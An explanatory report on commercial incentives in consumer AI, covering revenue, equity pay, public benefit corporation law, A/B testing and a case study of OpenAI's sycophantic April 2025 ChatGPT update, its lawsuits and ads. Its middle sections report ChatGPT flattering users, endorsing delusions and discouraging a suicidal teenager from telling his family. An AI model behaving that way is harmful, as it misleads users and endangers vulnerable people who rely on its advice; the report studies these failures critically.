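# Commercial incentives in consumer AI and the debate over AI leaders' pay and wealth

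## How AI companies make money and pay their leaders

Commercial incentives in consumer AI are the financial pressures and rewards that act on companies selling AI products to the public and on their leaders. The debate centres on frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns the maker of Grok. Several frontier developers have promised to put safety, or the benefit of humanity, first. They also need more money from investors than almost any earlier business, and their shares have made some of their leaders billionaires.

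Critics argue that financial incentives distort what AI companies build and promise. The companies respond that revenue pays for their work. In *The work now within reach*, Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues that growing use brings in revenue, which funds the next round of research and infrastructure. Both claims could easily be true of the same company. Judging which matters more in a given case requires knowing something about who the customers are, what the company owes, and what its leaders stand to gain.

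### Where the revenue comes from

Individuals mostly pay a fixed monthly subscription for a better model or higher usage limits. Businesses mostly pay for each token (a fragment of text, often a few letters long) that the model reads or writes. Advertising is the newest source of revenue. OpenAI places ads under answers on its free and $8-a-month plans, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today’s Top AI Platforms*, and takes a commission on purchases people make inside the chatbot.

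Sources of revenue vary a lot between AI companies. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 80% of it from business customers who pay by use, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also finance the company and sell it computing power. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a far larger public audience than Anthropic's Claude, and most of its users are on the free plan.

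Free users cost an AI company more than they cost an ordinary software company. Supplying one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute every answer afresh on expensive chips, a process called inference. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $4 billion on serving free users in 2025, which was 40% to 50% of its inference bill. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from about 300 million to about 900 million over that year, so the cost per person was probably a dollar a month or less. An AI company can respond by limiting free use, persuading people to subscribe, or selling their attention to advertisers. The same study put the possible yearly revenue from ChatGPT ads at $2 billion to $15 billion, or between half and nearly four times the 2025 cost of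 serving free users.

AI companies can also lose money when paying customers use their products heavily. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its expensive subscription, because people used it much more than expected (Fortune, 2025). With a flat fee, the company wants subscribers to stay but has to pay for each extra hour of use. A business customer who pays per token, by contrast, brings in more money with every request. Advertising also rewards frequent use, provided that the ads earn more than the answers cost.

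A bigger audience doesn't necessarily bring in more money. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), a study by academics at McGill University and elsewhere, found that in December 2025 Claude had under 0.5% of the market for AI assistants on phones, against about 12.5% for Gemini. Claude still earned 61% more mobile revenue than Gemini because it made over 40 times as much per user.

### Why investors look for growth

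Frontier developers have mostly spent far more than they earned. OpenAI, for one, had costs of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to audited documents that Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, described. Part of the reason is that models go out of date so fast. Sevilla and colleagues looked at the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. By their estimate OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue after paying for inference, where software companies typically keep 60% to 80%. This left a gross profit of about $2 billion, against some $5 billion of research spending in the four months before the launch. (The choice of four months is a bit arbitrary, as they say themselves, and Epoch AI has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.)

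Investors accept losses like these when they expect the business to grow much larger. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing company Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Growth can also improve a company's finances quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that Anthropic collected less than 70 cents for each dollar of computing costs at the end of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

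Spending that a company has already promised is a harder constraint. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a developer that wants capacity in 2029 may have to sign for it now. Kahn counted at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases that Anthropic had committed to, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully put the total for seven contracts at $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of it, or $441 billion, which is more than nine years of revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their use or leave at little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

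AI companies could not pay their bills if sales merely held steady. Anthropic told prospective investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." The company has been trying to narrow the gap between revenue and expenses by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. But an executive who has signed such contracts has a strong reason to worry about any product delay, including one for safety testing, whatever their personal view of the risk.

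### Shares, options and fortunes on paper

Equity is ownership of part of a company, usually in the form of shares. A share normally carries a claim on the company's value and a vote on matters such as who sits on the board, but a company can separate the two. It can issue shares without votes or give one share many votes. For example, Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single share with no claim on profits, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

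Companies pay leaders and staff in several forms of equity. Founders usually hold shares from the start. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to hand over a share once a condition is met, such as staying at the company for a set time. When the share price rises, an option gains a larger percentage than an RSU. Suppose a share trades at $83 and an employee holds an option to buy at $60. Using the option today would bring in $23. If the share rises by 10%, to $91.30, the option would bring in $31.30, a gain of 36%, while an RSU would gain 10%. If the share falls just below $60, using the option that day would bring in nothing, while the RSU would keep most of its value.

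Salary hardly matters to an executive with a large shareholding. A hypothetical chief executive with a salary of $1 million a year and 0.5% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion would hold shares worth $7.5 billion. A 1% move in the share price, which can happen on an ordinary day, would add or subtract $75 million, or 75 years' salary. Some boards explicitly tie pay to the company's market value, and Musk's share awards at Tesla and SpaceX are the best-known examples.

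The share price in turn depends mostly on what investors expect the company to earn in later years. Tully reported that Anthropic made a profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, on an adjusted measure that leaves out pay in shares and some other costs. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is over 450 times that profit at a yearly rate. News about growth can therefore add or remove more wealth in a day than the company has earned in its lifetime.

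An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Before an IPO in the United States, the company files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, disclosing its finances, risks, executive pay and who controls the company. The regulator can ask for more information, but it does not vouch for the filing's accuracy, and the filing can omit useful details. Strauss and O'Reilly complained that Anthropic's S-1 did not break down what the company earned through each of its big cloud partners or what it paid them.

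Anthropic filed for its IPO on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares on 18 November. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that share price, the valuation implies about 18 billion shares in total. Buyers therefore paid cash for roughly one share in eighteen, and the valuation applies the price they paid to all the rest.

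A founder whose stake is worth $15 billion at the latest price does not have $15 billion to spend, which is why people call it paper wealth. Agreements with the banks that run an IPO usually bar insiders from selling for some months. After that, a founder who sold everything at once would push the price down and owe tax on the gain, and might give up votes along with the shares. The stake can also lose value before anyone sells. In late October Tully gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Three weeks later it was $1.5 trillion, which made a 1% stake worth $3 billion to $5 billion less on paper. Still, paper wealth is real in most of the ways that matter for incentives. Its owner can borrow against it, sell it in portions or give it away, and so has good reason to care about the price.

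### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

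Until 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on what this duty means for directors. On 29 July, in a dispute over a financing that could take two investors from about 25% of a private PBC to nearly 85%, the Court of Chancery did so for the first time. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, explain the point at issue. When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, their duty is to get the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a PBC cannot have that as their only aim, since they must balance the other interests too. It dismissed the claims against the directors. (Simmerman and colleagues work at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also appears on the cover of Anthropic's S-1.)

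This gives valuable protection to a board that wants to hold back a risky product at the expense of profit, but it does much less to make an unwilling board do so. Under the statute, a director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. The public benefit does not create a duty to members of the public, so a user harmed by a product cannot sue directors for neglecting that benefit. Only stockholders can bring such a case, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's IPO price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, a threshold that a pension fund could easily meet but almost anyone else would struggle to.

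The company must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, setting out objectives, standards and facts. The board chooses the standards, though, and the law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own charter or bylaws do.

### Engagement measures and the A/B test

Companies know much more about how much people use their products than about whether that use does people good. Engagement means how often and how long people use a product. Common measures are daily and weekly active users (the number of people who open the product on a given day or in a given week), minutes or messages per visit, and retention (the share of new users who come back after, say, a week or a month). Companies can collect each of these easily and see the results the next morning.

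Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change to the product affects these measures. They give the current version to one group of users and the new version to another, and compare the results. As in a drug trial, people are assigned to the groups at random, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

A popular chatbot has enough users for the method to detect tiny effects. If each group had a million users, for example, 40.0% might return the next day with the old version and 40.3% with the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so the company could be confident that the new version raises the return rate. Across 900 million users, an increase of 0.3 points would mean 2.7 million more people returning each day.

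The new version might also seriously harm a few vulnerable people, raising the number of such cases from 10 in a million to 15. That 50% increase would be grave, but with counts this small, a difference of five is about what chance would produce anyway. The test would also miss the cases if nobody counted them or if they occurred after its two or three weeks were over. So the same test that clearly shows a small gain in retention can miss the harm entirely. A company could add a measure of harm or of users' long-term satisfaction to its tests, but it would have to define the measure, pay to collect it, and be willing to act on it when it conflicts with the retention figure.

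### Dividing effort between growth and safety

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out economists' standard way to think about a job in which one part is easy to measure and another is hard. It considers an employer (the principal) who rewards a worker (the agent) for measured results. In its leading example, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, and the teachers may drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever is on the test. Pay therefore affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work.

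A simple special case of the model fits an AI company. The agent could be a chief executive, a product team, or a whole company facing its investors. It puts effort t1 into growth and t2 into safety, and receives a reward of b1 for each unit of the first and b2 for each unit of the second. Effort has a cost:

½t1² + ½t2² + k·t1·t2

The squared terms make each further unit of effort harder than the last. The number k, here between 0 and 1, measures how much harder work on one task becomes when the agent is already busy with the other. Growth and safety might compete for an engineer's week, for example, or over a launch date.

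The agent chooses t1 and t2 to make reward minus cost as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of effort on a task brings in exactly what it costs, which gives two equations:

b1 = t1 + k·t2

b2 = t2 + k·t1

Multiplying the second equation by k and subtracting it from the first removes t2. Doing the reverse removes t1. The result is:

t1 = (b1 − k·b2) / (1 − k²)

t2 = (b2 − k·b1) / (1 − k²)

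Raising the reward for growth (b1) reduces the agent's effort on safety, because b1 has a minus sign in the formula for that effort. With k = 0.5, b1 = 1 and a reward for safety (b2) of 0.6, the agent puts 0.93 units of effort into growth and 0.13 into safety. If b1 rises to 1.1, safety effort halves to 0.07, even though nobody has cut the reward for safety or told the agent to care less about it. At b1 = 1.2, safety effort falls to zero.

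| Situation | k | b1 | b2 | Growth effort t1 | Safety effort t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Higher reward for growth | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Higher still | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Agent also values safety for itself | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| The same agent, higher reward for growth | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
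| Safety work helps growth | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Safety work helps growth, higher reward for growth | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.87 | 1.53 |

An employer can restore the lost safety effort by raising b2, here from 0.6 to 0.65, but only if there is some measure of safety to reward. Without one, Holmstrom and Milgrom show, the employer has to weaken the reward for the measured task. In the extreme case, where the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They also find that it helps to give the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another. An AI company can do some of this by not giving its safety staff growth targets, but it can't split the job of the chief executive, who has to decide between growth and safety and often owns the most shares.

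The numbers in the table are only illustrations. Nobody has measured b1, b2 or k for a real AI company. The halving depends on starting with very little safety effort and on treating b2 as pay alone, which omits several things that could matter a great deal.

One is intrinsic motivation. Many people in AI companies say they took the job because of the risks, and some would do safety work without being rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper allows for this by assuming that workers enjoy their work up to a point. In the simple version of the model, intrinsic motivation acts like a higher b2. If caring about safety is worth an extra 0.3 to the agent, safety effort starts at 0.53, and the same rise in b1 reduces it by only an eighth.

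Reputation and legal liability also encourage safety, though less predictably. The model covers a single choice, while a company that harms its users may lose customers, staff and political goodwill for years. Lawsuits can make carelessness very expensive, but the company tends to pay long after the launch, perhaps after the executive responsible has sold shares. To the extent that investors foresee these losses, the share price already includes some reward for safety, so the value of a founder's equity does not depend only on growth.

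Some customers pay for safety. A bank that builds on a model wants it to be reliable and hard to manipulate, and it can insist on this because business customers can often leave at short notice. In that market, safety work may make growth easier, so that k is negative and a stronger reward for growth also increases safety effort. This is much less likely for harms that the paying customer doesn't notice or bear, such as a user's slow-growing dependence on a chatbot or a catastrophe that falls mostly on other people.

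## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it a few days later. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Users had liked the new version in tests, which makes the episode a natural case for examining the influence of commercial pressure. It is also unusually well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of its mistakes and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

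### Release and withdrawal

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model. The April update combined several changes to it, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

OpenAI put each new version through four kinds of checks. Automated tests scored it on maths, coding and chat. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company called a "vibe check". OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product.

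The April update did well on the automated tests, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company later said it made "the wrong call" when it released the update based on the good results, despite the testers' concerns, which nobody could quantify.

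The reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less forgiving account of the same decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers had made many candidate versions, and that one, later called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. Three employees said that this team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could describe the same complaint, since excessive flattery is a problem of tone, but they differ on how clear the warning was.

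The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

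HH was the default for only about four days. OpenAI then went back to the version it had released in late March, called GG internally, which was also sycophantic. GG was one of the recent updates that Altman said at the time had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

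### How training on approval produces flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and scores each one using several reward signals, for example for whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The company then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeats this across many prompts.

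In April OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a reasonable thing to do, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The trouble comes from how the signals combine. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one. A primary signal scores the frank answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' approval runs the other way, at 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If w is the weight on approval, the total is:

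score = (1 − w) × primary + w × approval

| Weight on approval (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.55 | Frankness |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.59 | Frankness |
| 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.64 | Flattery |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how changes that seem harmless one at a time can do damage together. If three changes each moved 0.15 of the weight towards approval, frankness would stay ahead after any one or two of them, but flattery would be ahead after all three. OpenAI similarly believes that its changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

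A model can learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. Users press thumbs-up because an answer was pleasant, engineers train on these ratings because they usually catch bad answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well. *Helpful, harmless, honest*, a 2025 paper on the limits of training with human feedback, also describes sycophancy as a by-product of good intentions, because assuming that the user is right is an easy way to appear helpful. The paper cites an experiment in which models got much worse at simple arithmetic after a user asserted that 1 + 1 = 956446.

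Someone told that their business plan is brilliant can approve of the answer within seconds but may not find out that it was wrong until a year later, when the rating is already part of the training data. In its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the error because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get them in the test too, whether its answers are better or just more flattering. The automated tests and safety tests didn't depend on users' reactions, but none of them measured sycophancy. Only the human testers sensed that something was off, and OpenAI overruled them. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behaviour problems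 as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good.

### Return rates and growth targets

OpenAI had not always paid much attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the reporters write, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure.

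OpenAI says it does not try to hold people's attention. That August, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also wrote that it checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and that satisfied users will decide to subscribe.

The return rate is probably a better measure of usefulness than time spent, because a person who gets an answer in two minutes and comes back every day adds little to time spent but a lot to the return rate. But people may also come back to a chatbot that tells them they're right. Users were more likely to return to HH, so a company that ignored time spent entirely could still have picked it.

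In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told reporters that his message described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. That target was unremarkable for a consumer product whose weekly audience roughly tripled that year. It is more telling that the company's managers saw the safer model as a commercial problem. The reporting does not establish that the target then made ChatGPT more flattering.

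### Experiments on flattering advice

The best evidence on whether people reward sycophancy comes from a study done outside OpenAI, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 models from seven developers over 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done, and compared the responses with human judgements. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51% of the cases.

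Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat. All three experiments randomly assigned participants to one of the two kinds of reply. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

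| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Would return for similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

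In the live chat, these differences made people 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to make amends and 13% more willing to use the AI again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. A friendlier tone didn't change the effect on people's judgement, and neither did telling them that an AI had written the reply. Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and if users can't tell flattery from fair advice, their ratings won't correct the flattery.

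The live chat compared two extremes, though. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have preferred the first model partly because they disliked being told off. A tactful adviser who disagreed where it mattered might have done better than either. The researchers did try neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. All the participants lived in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do, which isn't always what people do.

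For a company, 13% is a fairly small gain from such an extreme difference in behaviour, since people were nearly as willing to return to a model that had condemned them. But ChatGPT's A/B tests can detect far smaller gains, and a company that picks the winning version every time will gradually accumulate them.

The newest published measurements also show sycophancy. *When the market asks no price*, a paper on the psychology of chatbot use, reports results from ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. On moral questions, models protected the user's self-image up to 46 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, they affirmed whichever side was asking, which is hard to explain as a sincere difference of moral opinion. Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that developers have since replaced,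 so the figures may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Heavy use and loneliness

A month before the flattering update, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI published a trial of how regular chatbot use affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

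People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. Critics of AI companies often cite this result, but it is a correlation, because the trial randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic while participants chose how much to use it. Adjusting for initial loneliness addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people talk to chatbots more, but an event during the month, such as a break-up, could still make somebody both lonelier and likely to talk to the chatbot more.

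Average loneliness across the whole sample fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants' loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end much more strongly than anything the researchers varied. A participant who began one point lonelier than another, on a four-point scale, finished about 0.88 points lonelier, other things being equal.

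The trial showed that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it, which bears more directly on commercial incentives. Participants randomly assigned to the text version used it for 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice and 6.16 minutes for the expressive voice. A company can therefore increase use by making a chatbot more engaging. The trial did not settle whether the extra minutes harm people. Most participants used the chatbot very little, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day, far less than the people in the worst reported cases.

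### Users in crisis

OpenAI began to hear of those cases before HH existed. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it could not have known how common such cases were.

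In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental health crises or emotional attachment to the chatbot. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The last two groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

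OpenAI acknowledges that estimates of such rare events are fragile. If its system wrongly flagged 3 in 10,000 users for psychosis or mania, those mistakes would make up over 40% of the 0.07%. The figures also can't show how many people ChatGPT made worse. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill or suicidal, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. The estimates do show how many people a change in the model's behaviour could affect.

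*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of delusions associated with AI, describes a study of chatbot conversations by Moore and colleagues. Conversations tended to continue for longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or ascribed grand significance to them. The causation could run either way, since a person deep in a delusion probably writes more and also draws out more agreement. Regardless, some of the most active users will be people in trouble, and a company that measures success by usage will count their heavy use as a success.

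OpenAI's models improved quickly once the company had its own test of how they handled difficult conversations about delusions and similar symptoms. Across more than 1,000 of these conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. Mental health clinicians who compared answers to hard cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, although any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. An outside comparison by Stanford psychiatrists and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but still poor at noticing harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

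### The lawsuits

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November the company faced five lawsuits over deaths.

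Many more lawsuits followed in 2026. A Canadian mother sued the company and Altman in June, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026) describes a July suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

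On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Kansas and West Virginia, also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that many of the accusations resemble those Meta had settled in August.

It was still unclear in late 2026 whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The families rely on claims such as negligence and product liability, which generally require them to show that a fault in the company's conduct or product caused the harm. Chat logs record exactly what ChatGPT wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of what the person would have done without it. HH was the default for four days, so most of the cases cannot depend on it. They concern how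 GPT-4o and its successors behaved over weeks and months, including after OpenAI knew it had a problem.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it cut off access to GPT-4o and other older models. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, this set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI restored access within about a week. Some people told the company that the new model was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend.

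These users may have valued the warm manner for good reasons, and not just because it flattered them. Cheng and colleagues found that tone and sycophancy are separable, since a cold reply that affirmed bad behaviour had the same effect on people's judgement as a warm one. In principle, a company could therefore offer warmth without flattery. OpenAI has tried something like this by letting people choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Altman said in October 2025 that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more of a friend again.

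Still, the protests changed OpenAI's commercial incentives. In April, vocal users had complained about too much flattery, so removing it helped the company's reputation. In August, vocal users complained about losing one of the most agreeable models it had made. A company that simply followed its customers would have made its models less agreeable in April and more agreeable in August.

### Commercial pressure or measurement error

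OpenAI seems to have released HH mostly because of a measurement error. A non-profit could easily have made the same mistake if it had trained a chatbot on people's approval and then checked it by asking whether people approved. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from all seven developers, including models anyone can download for free, so OpenAI's growth targets can't be the main cause. HH also embarrassed OpenAI and brought it no benefit.

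Commercial pressure better explains why this error went unnoticed. OpenAI had been tracking return rates for two years and could compare them across candidate versions, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. It could easily have built one, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The economists' model of a job with one measured task and one unmeasured task would predict roughly this outcome. OpenAI also had warning. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who had studied how vulnerable people used its earlier models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

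OpenAI's decision to return to GG is harder to attribute to ignorance, because Altman had already publicly called it too sycophantic when the company made it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The stated reason was GG's ability in maths, science and coding, which has commercial value but also benefits users. How bad the decision looks depends on whether anyone at OpenAI first tried to estimate the harm to vulnerable users, and neither the company nor the reporters say.

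GPT-5 is the strongest evidence against a purely commercial reading. OpenAI released a less validating model, kept making it safer through October, and put up with complaints that it was cold. The Code Orange followed that month. Managers now knew that flattery was dangerous and that removing it put users off, so any safety they gave up to win users back would have been given up deliberately. To judge whether that happened, outsiders would need to see sycophancy scores next to return rates for each version OpenAI has tested since. The company has the return rates and, since its promises of May 2025, should have the sycophancy scores too. If the lawsuits in San Francisco reach the stage where each side must hand over documents, the families' lawyers will presumably ask for both.

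## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began placing ads under some of ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, and by late October it was selling them in 89 countries. Ads let OpenAI make money from people who never subscribe. They also give it a second set of customers, advertisers, whose interests can differ from those of users.

### From a last resort to a global business

At Harvard in May 2024, Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI's business and described the combination of ads and AI as "uniquely unsettling". He added that he would accept ads if nothing else could give everyone access to good AI services, which is close to the reason OpenAI gives for them today. The reversal is therefore less complete than headlines such as The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026) suggest.

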